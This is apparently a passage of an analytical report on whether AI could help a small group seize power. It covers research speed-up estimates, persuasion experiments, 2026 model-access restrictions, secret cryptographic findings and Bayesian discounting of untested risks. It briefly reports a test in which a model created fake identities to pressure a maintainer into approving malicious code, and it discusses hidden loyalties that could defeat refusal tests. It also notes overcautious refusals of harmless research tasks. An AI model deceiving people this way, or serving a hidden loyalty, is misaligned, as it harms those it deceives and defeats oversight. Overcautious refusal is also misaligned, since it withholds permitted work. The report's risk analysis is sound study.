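METR's estimate influenced them more than any other source. They take it to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what you get by attributing 80% of the measured acceleration to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They treat this mismatch as a failure of their model, but it is also some reason to suspect that METR's estimate is too high. How strong a reason depends on how much one trusted the model beforehand.

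Their methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so a mistake in that data would shift their dates together, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasts of this kind can also change a lot on little evidence. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own efficiency trend, based on tests of eight tasks, into the AI Futures Project's earlier model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

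Other forecasters erred in the same direction. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The biosecurity experts who forecast AI's virology scores also expected slower progress, but then overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. AI research could follow the same pattern, with quick progress on well-defined tasks and much less effect on the parts of the work that no test measures.

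### Anthropic's own assessments

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats automated research partly as a problem of power, warning that AI under human control could advance technology quickly enough to upset the balance of power within and between countries. For example, an authoritarian regime might turn a growing lead in AI into a lead in science, and then into new means of war and surveillance. Anthropic thought the stakes could be a multiple of those in any of its other threat models, which include biological weapons, but its staff did not agree on a probability.

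Anthropic rated the power-related risk "very low" for the models of the time. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and from new ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". So Anthropic considered the power-related risk the smallest at the time, but potentially the largest. It based the low rating on evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was still far from automating research, not on a lack of evidence for the risk.

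That evidence was getting weaker. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On another, a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched a junior researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The company therefore relied on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests that they were not all measuring the same thing.

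METR (2026) reviewed the assessment and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because the survey was weak. In an updated review (2026), METR still considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, citing its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

Anthropic's position had changed by its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said in the report that Claude wrote a large majority of the code it merged, and that its research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR saw. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just below two times, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa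 (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the research abilities of public models were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Researchers can therefore study this precursor in current models, but may be unable to measure it when it becomes dangerous.

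### Political persuasion

Experiments on persuasion are much larger than those on biology, because it is cheap to have someone argue with a chatbot for ten minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with AI, covering 19 models and 707 issues. Talking to GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a short written message did, and talking to GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

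Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but around 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. Persuasion training also made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, which counts against the idea that a plotter could keep this ability to themselves.

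Opinions about candidates can be harder to shift. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. An AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. The effects were about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland.

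*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring uplift because it compared GPT-4 with human persuaders. In the trial, 900 people debated either a person or the model. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters about 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without that information, it had no clear advantage. This conflicts somewhat with the much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that tailoring had a small effect.

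These effects could matter in a close election, and so could help a leader who wants to dismantle a democracy from office. But researchers paid the participants to take part, while ordinary voters can ignore a chatbot or consult a rival one. The effects are weaker evidence about a coup, because if Naunihal Singh is right, soldiers join a coup when they expect others to, whatever they think of the plotter. An experiment more relevant to coups would test whether AI could make people believe that everyone else had already given in.

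### Whether the AI would refuse

An AI that refused to help would be of little use to a plotter. Researchers could already test whether current models refuse by asking them to plan the cancellation of an election, or to train a successor that obeys only the company's chief executive. Forethought wants developers to write rules against such help and have several independent groups test whether models follow them. But there seems to be no established public test of refusal to help with a coup, comparable to the virology questions or the practice networks for hacking. This part of the evidence gap exists mostly because few people have worked on it.

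Such a test could easily miss a plotter who divides the work into pieces that each look lawful, because a model that refused to "plan a coup" might still help with every piece. The test would also need legitimate requests for comparison, since otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Overcaution is a real problem. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight harmless research tasks in TasteVal.

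A model's answers to questions may also reveal little about what it would do when working on its own. In a UK AI Security Institute test that Bot Mutiny mentions, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. A refusal test would therefore need to record what models do during long tasks as well as how they answer direct requests.

A good test result for the public model might not apply to the version a plotter would use. Anthropic's February report covers a variant of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and a Claude model for US national security customers. The company had ordinary reasons for making both, and found no specific concern about sabotage in either. But the people in the best position to stage a coup are also the most likely to have a version that refuses less. Researchers have also demonstrated hidden loyalties in experimental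 models. An AI with such a loyalty might pass the test because it refuses everyone except the person it serves.

### Abilities without a good test

Political strategy is hard to test because nobody can find out what would have happened if a leader had taken different advice. Evaluators can ask a model about past coups or have it play a simulated crisis against other models. But its training data may cover those coups, and the simulated politicians behave as the designers expect, while real opponents hide their intentions and learn from each move.

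Weapons development involves prototypes, test ranges and factories, and governments keep the results secret. Public tests cover some chemical and biological knowledge but little that is relevant to drones or missiles. Anthropic is concerned about automated research in fields such as robotics, energy and cyberwarfare, but it uses AI research as a stand-in for all of them because it understands that field best. This could overstate or understate progress in the other fields. Software experiments give results within hours, so AI research may advance much faster than fields that require building physical things. A model could also become good at designing weapons without this showing in its AI research scores.

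The ability to command automated forces may be the hardest to test, since the armies in the coup scenarios don't exist yet. A simulation could show whether AI can coordinate thousands of drones, but not whether the drones would still work together if their communications failed or if half of them came from a different manufacturer. Armies will eventually test such systems, but the public may never learn the results.

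### Why the parts may not add up

A model could pass all the available tests and still be unable to combine the abilities into a decisive advantage. In AI research, for example, models already write most of Anthropic's code and beat experts at designing experiments in TasteVal, yet METR found that they couldn't take over the most important parts of training. They may lack judgment about which problem to work on, or something else that no benchmark includes. The Active Site trial found a similar gap between answering biology questions and doing the laboratory work.

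Small weaknesses also add up. If a plot has six stages and the AI has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others, it has only a 26% chance of completing all six. Someone who fails to seize a capital may be imprisoned before they can try again, whereas a hacker can retry after a failed attempt. A plotter also can't rehearse the whole operation without risking discovery, so the coup itself would be the first test of all the stages together.

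The tests compare AI with a fixed standard, such as an expert's best score or an undefended network, but an advantage over other people depends on what those people can do. If both sides in an election use equally persuasive chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out. Speed in one area also doesn't remove delays in another. For example, faster software research won't make a factory build robots sooner.

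Poor scores on these tests wouldn't rule out a coup, because a president with an obedient robot army could stage one without most of the abilities they measure. For coups that depend on having better AI than rivals, the most informative measurement would compare the best models each group controls, including unreleased ones.

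## Whether any group has held a decisive lead so far

The objection's second premise is that nobody has yet observed a decisive strategic advantage. Three events in 2026 come closest to contradicting it. Anthropic kept a model that was exceptionally good at hacking for itself and its partners, the US government forced two of the best models off the market, and two companies kept secret some weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. Any of these would count as a decisive advantage only if the holder had the means to overpower a state and enough time to use them.

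### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but decided against a public release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that could use the model for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. On June 2, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the program's extension to about 150 more organizations. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

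Exclusive access therefore lasted nine weeks from the announcement, or perhaps three months from the partners' first use. Anthropic's lead over other developers was shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview on the AI Security Institute's practice network within weeks. By mid-June, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, referred to other models with comparable hacking abilities.

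Anthropic and its partners kept their advantage over the public for longer, though. According to the website mythos.one, Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but it passes risky requests, including those about hacking, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In October, security professionals still had to apply to Anthropic for fuller access.

No public evidence suggests that Mythos Preview could have overpowered a state. Its best-known success was against a small, undefended practice network. A plotter could also seize an army by hacking only if that army ran on hackable weapons, and today's armies still depend mostly on soldiers.

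Besides the model, Anthropic held a valuable stock of unfixed software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. For many of them, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets the company prove later that it knew about a flaw without revealing it now. An attacker with that stock might have been able to carry out spying and sabotage on a scale few governments could match. But crippling a government through sabotage would not necessarily put anyone else in power.

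### Whether the model made a coup more plausible

One reason to think it did is that a plotter would need fewer accomplices. Cutting the capital's communications at the crucial hour once took a team of skilled hackers, any of whom might talk. With a model like Mythos Preview, two or three people might be enough. The model can't replace soldiers, but if Naunihal Singh is right that soldiers join a coup when they believe everyone else has given in, cutting them off from one another could do much to win them over.

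Another reason is that a private company decided who could protect themselves first. Anthropic appears to have chosen sensibly, since its partners run much of the world's software. But no public body set the criteria, and a company with worse leaders could use the same procedure to favor its allies. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Forethought had warned that executives could use safety as a reason to keep the best AI for a small group. These cases show that such a restriction can look entirely reasonable, which would also make it good cover for executives who wanted to do that.

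The reply is that the ability spread quickly and that defenders used it first. Anyone relying on having the only such model would have had to act within weeks. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June. A plotter can't use a flaw once it is fixed, but the figure counts flaws found rather than flaws fixed. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an August industry letter that called this period a "defenders' window" and urged organizations to use it. The letter also predicted more numerous and more complicated AI attacks in the months ahead.

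Rapid spread eases the worry about private control, because a company can't decide for long who gets protected if its rivals can offer the same protection a month later. It does little to ease the worry that people will need fewer accomplices. If many companies sell the ability, and eventually anyone can download it, more small groups can attempt sabotage, and only better defenses will stop them. Mythos Preview therefore slightly strengthens the case that AI could help a traditional coup, but it adds much less support for scenarios in which one group is far ahead of everyone else.

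Short leads could still matter if the same company is first with every new generation of models, since it may have a head start of a month or two each time. That would be dangerous once a group could do something irreversible in two months. No known model would have made that possible.

### The June withdrawal

On the evening of June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. It couldn't work out in that time which users were foreign, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, three days after releasing Fable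 5.

The government's stated reason was a possible "jailbreak", a way to bypass the models' safeguards against hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the United States had previously applied export controls to AI training chips, but never to a model. The order came ten days after the White House set up a voluntary system for reviewing models up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the executive order behind that system expressly said it created no licensing requirement.

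The department began to ease its controls two weeks later. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. These partners included major US companies and government agencies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after the models had been offline for 18 days.

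The government had the legal power to decide who could use the models, though it never took possession of them. For about four days at the end of June, it let approved organizations use Mythos 5 while other customers waited. This gave the approved organizations little advantage, because other developers' models had comparable hacking abilities and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models.

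The episode still bears on the coup scenarios, though its implications differ for a company and a head of state. It counts against the idea that a chief executive could openly build up power through exclusive access, since the government shut down the company's two best products in one evening with only a letter. An executive who kept a model secret would not be vulnerable in the same way, because officials can't restrict something they don't know about.

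The same letter is evidence of how quickly a head of state can take control of access to AI through the executive branch. The motive is disputed. Lawfare's article argued that the action looked like an overreaction at best and, at worst, part of "a vindictive campaign to punish Anthropic". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. In October, another Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice. By then OpenAI had also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A president with this power could try to deny the best AI to political opponents. There is no sign that the administration did so in June, when both the approved and the excluded companies were mostly ordinary businesses.

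### The restricted cryptographic findings

The most secret of the three cases is also the hardest to judge. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", had each discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. A software update alone won't remove them, because the mathematics itself is at fault, so users have to switch to different algorithms. The new "post-quantum" standards, which mathematicians designed to resist quantum computers, don't have these weaknesses.

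Both companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. At least a few others know something about the findings. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects statements from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet company, who says the company "was briefed on something", and from British officials, who confirm that an undisclosed discovery exists. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the people who know the details appear to have sworn secrecy.

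Soghoian also asks whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, had already found the weaknesses. If so, the agency may have held this lead for years before any AI company did, though outsiders have no way to check.

Official descriptions of the danger differ in tone. On December 2, NSA (2026) called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the agency and two other government offices said in a joint statement, quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both could be true if an attack is possible but very expensive, or needs more work before anyone can use it.

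The cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that the problem probably affects 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet uses. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of these curves was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. They may call a code broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged as investors tried to understand the warnings.

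If the weaknesses allow a practical attack, they would be more useful to a state or a plotter than anything known about Mythos Preview. Whoever had the attack might read an opponent's messages, learn which officers were wavering, or forge the digital signature a device uses to check that an update is genuine. Switching algorithms would not fully solve the problem because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, and slower organizations will be exposed for longer.

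Even a practical attack would probably not be decisive on its own. Allied codebreakers read a great deal of German military traffic in the Second World War, but the Allies still needed armies to win the war. Others may also discover the attack. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third could too, although it is unclear from the statement whether the two found the same ones.

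Control over such discoveries may now be moving from the companies to the government. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their cryptography work. The NSA has proposed that researchers who continue be required to have security clearances and show the agency their findings first. Soghoian thinks that telling the companies to stop is unwise and won't work. If the NSA's rules did work, one intelligence agency would learn of new attacks before almost anyone else, including the legislators who are supposed to oversee it.

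Anthropic has published other cryptographic results in full. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affects any system in use. In November, the company published work on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, which outside cryptographers judged harmless in practice. Publishing only harmless results in full is responsible, but it leaves the findings that matter most for power out of the published record.

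### How far apart the competitors are

Leads in AI performance have mostly been short. On the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's index of exploit-writing implies that Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of GPT-5.5, with wide margins of error. The gap can be larger on long tasks such as taking over the institute's practice network, where China's Kimi K3 made much less progress than the strongest US models. All these results come from hacking tests, so they may not hold for military planning or AI research.

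The gap in computing power between the United States and China is much wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In November, Epoch AI estimated that this was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100s. Epoch AI expects the Huawei site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

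China's shortage of chips will probably last. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two suggests that Nvidia's total output of computing power will fall from about 200 times Huawei's to about 100 times. These figures cover only two companies, and Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, so the gap between the countries is smaller.

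So far, the difference in hardware has not produced a comparable difference in ability. At the rate of efficiency gains that Forethought cites, a developer with 7% of the leader's computing power should be almost two and a half years behind. Yet Chinese models have been only months behind on many tests. Leading companies don't use all their computing power to train one model, and followers can learn from the leaders' published work and from their models' answers. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that U.S. export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI.

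Hardware could matter more if AI takes over AI research, because a company with fourteen times the computing power could then run about fourteen times as many automated researchers. So the 2026 figures show that a large hardware advantage can come with only a small lead in ability, but they don't show that this will always be the case.

### Precursors and hidden leads

Nobody is publicly known to have held a decisive strategic advantage through AI. The 2026 cases are precursors, since each involved something a group plotting to seize power might well need: exclusive access to a model, legal control over who uses it, or a secret way to break other people's encryption. But Anthropic had no force that could have exploited its head start, the government's restrictions left rival models on sale, and the companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses reported them to the state.

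That answer depends heavily on what developers choose to reveal. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for weeks before the public heard of it, and the cryptographic weaknesses were found in tests on models that are still unreleased. In both cases, outsiders learned of the lead because those who held it wanted defenders to prepare. A group that intended to use its lead against everyone else would keep it secret for as long as it could.

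A hidden decisive advantage seems unlikely at present, because its owner would need a model far beyond any released one and a way to turn it into force. METR's assessment of Anthropic offers some direct evidence, because it covered unreleased models and found much less acceleration than a runaway lead would require. There seems to be no comparable public study of unreleased models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any Chinese developer, or of what intelligence agencies have built.

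## What the difference in evidence does to the estimate of risk

The objection's fourth premise is that a risk deserves less weight when its main premises are untested. If "weight" means probability, this rule is too simple, because how far an estimate should fall depends on what people would have seen by now if the danger were real, and on how rough the estimate was to begin with.

### When silence counts

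Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the observation if the danger is real ÷ chance of the observation if it is not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI will one day let a small group seize lasting power. Suppose also that warning signs appear only if the danger is real, and that none have appeared yet. If a real danger had a 50% chance of showing signs by now, their absence halves the odds to 1 to 18, and the probability falls to about 5.3%. If that chance were only 10%, the odds would fall to 1 to 10 and the probability to about 9.1%.

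The absence of warning signs is therefore evidence of lower risk only to the extent that we should have expected to see them. If Forethought is right that coups need far more capable AI than existed in 2025, a decisive strategic advantage was unlikely to appear by the end of 2026 even if the risk is high, so its absence should lower the estimate only a little.

This reply is easy to abuse, because someone who always expects the signs a few years later never has to lower their estimate. Advocates can avoid the problem by naming signs and dates in advance. The AI Futures Project has come close to this with its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If several years passed without one, that would be strong evidence against scenarios that need a runaway lead. Suppose the danger, if real, had a 70% chance of producing a visible decisive lead by 2035. If nobody had seen one by then, an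 initial risk estimate of 10% should fall to about 3.2%.

Some possible signs of a dangerous lead have already appeared. Suppose the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, which METR reported in 2026, had a 60% chance of happening by now in a world heading for such a lead and a 30% chance otherwise. Observing it would double the odds, raising an estimate of 10% to about 18%. The 60% and 30% are guesses, and anyone who thinks the doubling was equally likely in both worlds has no reason to change the estimate.

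Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* challenges this account, on which missing evidence is informative when people had good reason to expect evidence. Brewer objects that geologists who study the distant past treat missing evidence as informative even though they seldom had much chance of finding any. Brewer argues instead that appeals to missing evidence are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. This fits the dispute over AI fairly well, since asking why nobody has gained a decisive lead directs attention to how quickly rivals catch up, which researchers can measure. But this gives researchers a good reason to investigate a hypothesis without showing that it is improbable.

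Nobody would stage a coup to test AI, whether the risk was high or low, so the lack of such a test does not change the estimate of risk. A lack of warning signs could lower the estimate, because signs would be more likely to appear if the risk were high.

Active Site's laboratory trial tested for an effect, so its null result is some evidence against one. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would still have had a 64% chance of finding no significant difference. If AI made no difference, that chance would have been about 95%. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%. The full data would lower these probabilities somewhat further, because the AI group did slightly worse than the control group.

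### The case for a discount

A better argument for giving power concentration less weight is that estimates of its risk are rough, and a rough estimate is especially likely to be too high when it is the highest of several. In 2006, the decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse. Someone who chooses the option with the highest rating should expect it to turn out worse than its rating, even if each rating is correct on average. An option usually gets the top rating partly because it is good and partly because its rating is too high by chance.

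Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest examples, in which all the options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve. The highest rating exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three, and 1.54 with ten. This excess shrinks when the best option is well ahead of the rest, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer’s Curse"* (2007) fixes a mistake in their simulation. With three options one standard deviation apart, the average excess is 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.22.

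Ranking the world's most pressing problems involves this kind of selection. So does a donor's informal comparison of charities, according to Coverage Critic (2019), because the donor is searching for the best option under uncertainty and possible bias, even without writing down a formula. But errors that affect every option equally distort the ranking less, because they raise or lower all the ratings together. Much of the uncertainty about power concentration is of this kind. If AI improves more slowly than expected, estimates of both coup risk and misuse risk are probably too high, and their order may not change.

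Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have believed without that estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something similar for donations in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). In his opening example, most people would trust a restaurant's average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than another's average of 5 stars from three reviews, but someone who looked only at the averages would choose the second restaurant.

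The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time. A beer with three five-star reviews then gets 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70. Estimates of a charity's value have no equivalent of a review count, so Karnofsky used the estimate's likely error. If the prior and the error both follow a bell curve, this adjustment, called shrinkage, averages the prior and the raw estimate, weighting each by one divided by its squared standard deviation.

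Shrinkage supports part of premise 4, because a rougher estimate should move further toward the prior. But it doesn't justify a fixed discount for every untested risk, because the adjustment also depends on how far the estimate was from the prior, and an estimate below the prior should go up. Karnofsky opposed multiplying rough estimates by a figure such as 10% or 20%, since nothing ensures that the figure matches the weakness of the evidence.

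The estimate then depends on the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. If there are many comparable options, statisticians can estimate the prior from the options themselves, an approach called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a statistician, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach. BeerAdvocate could do something similar because it had thousands of beers. There is no comparable list of AI-enabled coups or of biological attacks by people using AI.

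Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would distrust the numbers even after such an adjustment. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do, but there are none for human extinction caused by AI. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the risk of large ones, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. The third is to rely on forecasters' judgment, but forecasters disagree. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

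A forecaster's good record is weak evidence that their estimates for rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. Someone could therefore overestimate every very rare danger and still have an excellent record.

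Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about extinction, but much of it applies to coups. Davidson's 10% estimate for the United States also rests on personal judgment. Past coups by human soldiers provide a reference class, but they don't show how much AI would change the chance of success. Estimates of biological risk have a similar weakness, and it may be even harder to judge those forecasters by their track records, because the probabilities are so low. The median forecast of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 was 0.3%, and at that level Narayanan and Kapoor's two forecasters would be almost impossible to tell apart.

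Unreliability alone doesn't show that an estimate is too high. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty also kept them from being confident that restricting AI would do more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor do have separate reasons to suspect overestimates, such as the tendency of people who worry about AI to join the groups that make the forecasts. That suspicion is reasonable for power concentration, where a few dozen specialists have done most of the work, and for biosecurity experts, who chose a career in preventing epidemics.

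### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows what shrinkage can and can't do. Each danger has a score that combines how likely it is with how bad it would be. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra point means ten times as much harm. A score of 1 is 10 units of harm, 2 is 100 and 3 is 1,000.

Before studying either danger, an analyst expects each to score about 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst then estimates misuse at 2, with an error of 0.5, and power concentration at 3, with an error of 1.5. The larger error reflects the weaker evidence for power concentration.

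1. Find the weights by dividing one by each squared standard deviation. The prior gets a weight of 1, the misuse estimate 4 and the concentration estimate 0.44.
2. Take the weighted averages. For misuse, (1 × 1 + 4 × 2) ÷ 5 = 1.8. For power concentration, (1 × 1 + 0.44 × 3) ÷ 1.44 = 1.62.
3. Convert the scores back into units of harm. This gives the median, the level that the true harm is equally likely to be above or below. It is 63 units for misuse and 41 for power concentration.
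4. Find the uncertainty that remains. The squared standard deviation is one divided by the total weight, which gives standard deviations of 0.45 for misuse and 0.83 for power concentration.
5. Calculate the expected harm, which is the average over all the possibilities. It is about 107 units for misuse and 258 for power concentration.

| | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 100 units | 1,000 units |
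| Share of the final score that comes from the estimate | 80% | 31% |
| Score after shrinkage | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| Median harm | 63 | 41 |
| Expected harm | about 107 | about 258 |

The raw estimate put the harm from power concentration at ten times the harm from misuse. After shrinkage, misuse has the higher median, but power concentration still has the higher expected harm. Because the scores are logarithmic, an error upward changes the harm far more than an equal error downward. If the true score for power concentration is one point above its median of 1.62, the harm is about 410 units, and if it is one point below, the harm is about 4. Their average is 207, five times the median harm. Misuse has a narrower range, so its expected harm is less than twice its median.

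With the same numbers, the optimizer's curse is greater for the estimate with the larger error. Suppose the two dangers were in fact equally bad. When the raw estimates put power concentration first, its score would be too high by 1.14 points on average, a factor of about 14. The average excess for misuse, when it came first, would be only 0.13 points, a factor of about 1.3. An analyst should therefore be much more suspicious of a ranking that puts the untested danger first.

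Whether the median or the expected harm matters depends on the question. The median supports the objector's view that misuse is probably the larger danger in this example, since after shrinkage there is only a 42% chance that power concentration is worse. Expected harm is the usual guide for dividing money between dangers, because a small chance of something terrible can justify buying insurance. So someone could accept the whole discount, agree that power concentration is probably the smaller danger, and still have a reason to spend more on it.

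### Why critics distrust the tail

The expected harm from power concentration depends heavily on cases far above the median. About 5% of the possibilities exceed 1,000 units, and they contribute about 60% of the expected harm. Nobody has observed anything in that range, and the bell curve was chosen because it makes the arithmetic easy.

Before the analyst makes any estimate, the prior has a median harm of 10 units but an expected harm of about 142, which is more than the 107 for misuse after careful study. A danger that nobody had examined would therefore have a higher expected harm than misuse, only because nobody had ruled out the worst cases. Karnofsky criticized naive calculations for failing to penalize ignorance, and in this calculation, ignorance raises the estimated harm.

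His own formula avoids the problem by applying the bell curve to the value itself rather than to its logarithm. Suppose the value of an action typically differs from zero by about one unit, and someone claims that one action is worth X units, with an error also equal to X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 units shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so the more extravagant claim ends up with the lower adjusted value.

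Karnofsky wanted this result because of a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging. A stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an enormous number of people. If the number is large enough, paying seems worthwhile even if the threat is extremely unlikely to be real. Under Karnofsky's formula, naming a larger number makes the threat less persuasive. The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that the correct prior in such cases is neither a bell curve nor its logarithmic version. He agreed with Karnofsky that people should shrink estimates, but disagreed about which extreme outcomes the prior should allow.

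That disagreement affects how misuse compares with power concentration. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, the expected harms become about 44 for misuse and 29 for power concentration, so misuse is higher on both measures. Limiting the maximum harm has a similar effect. If neither danger could cause more than 1,000 units of harm, the expected harms would be about 106 for misuse and 152 for power concentration. With a limit of 300 units, they would be almost equal, at 93 and 94.

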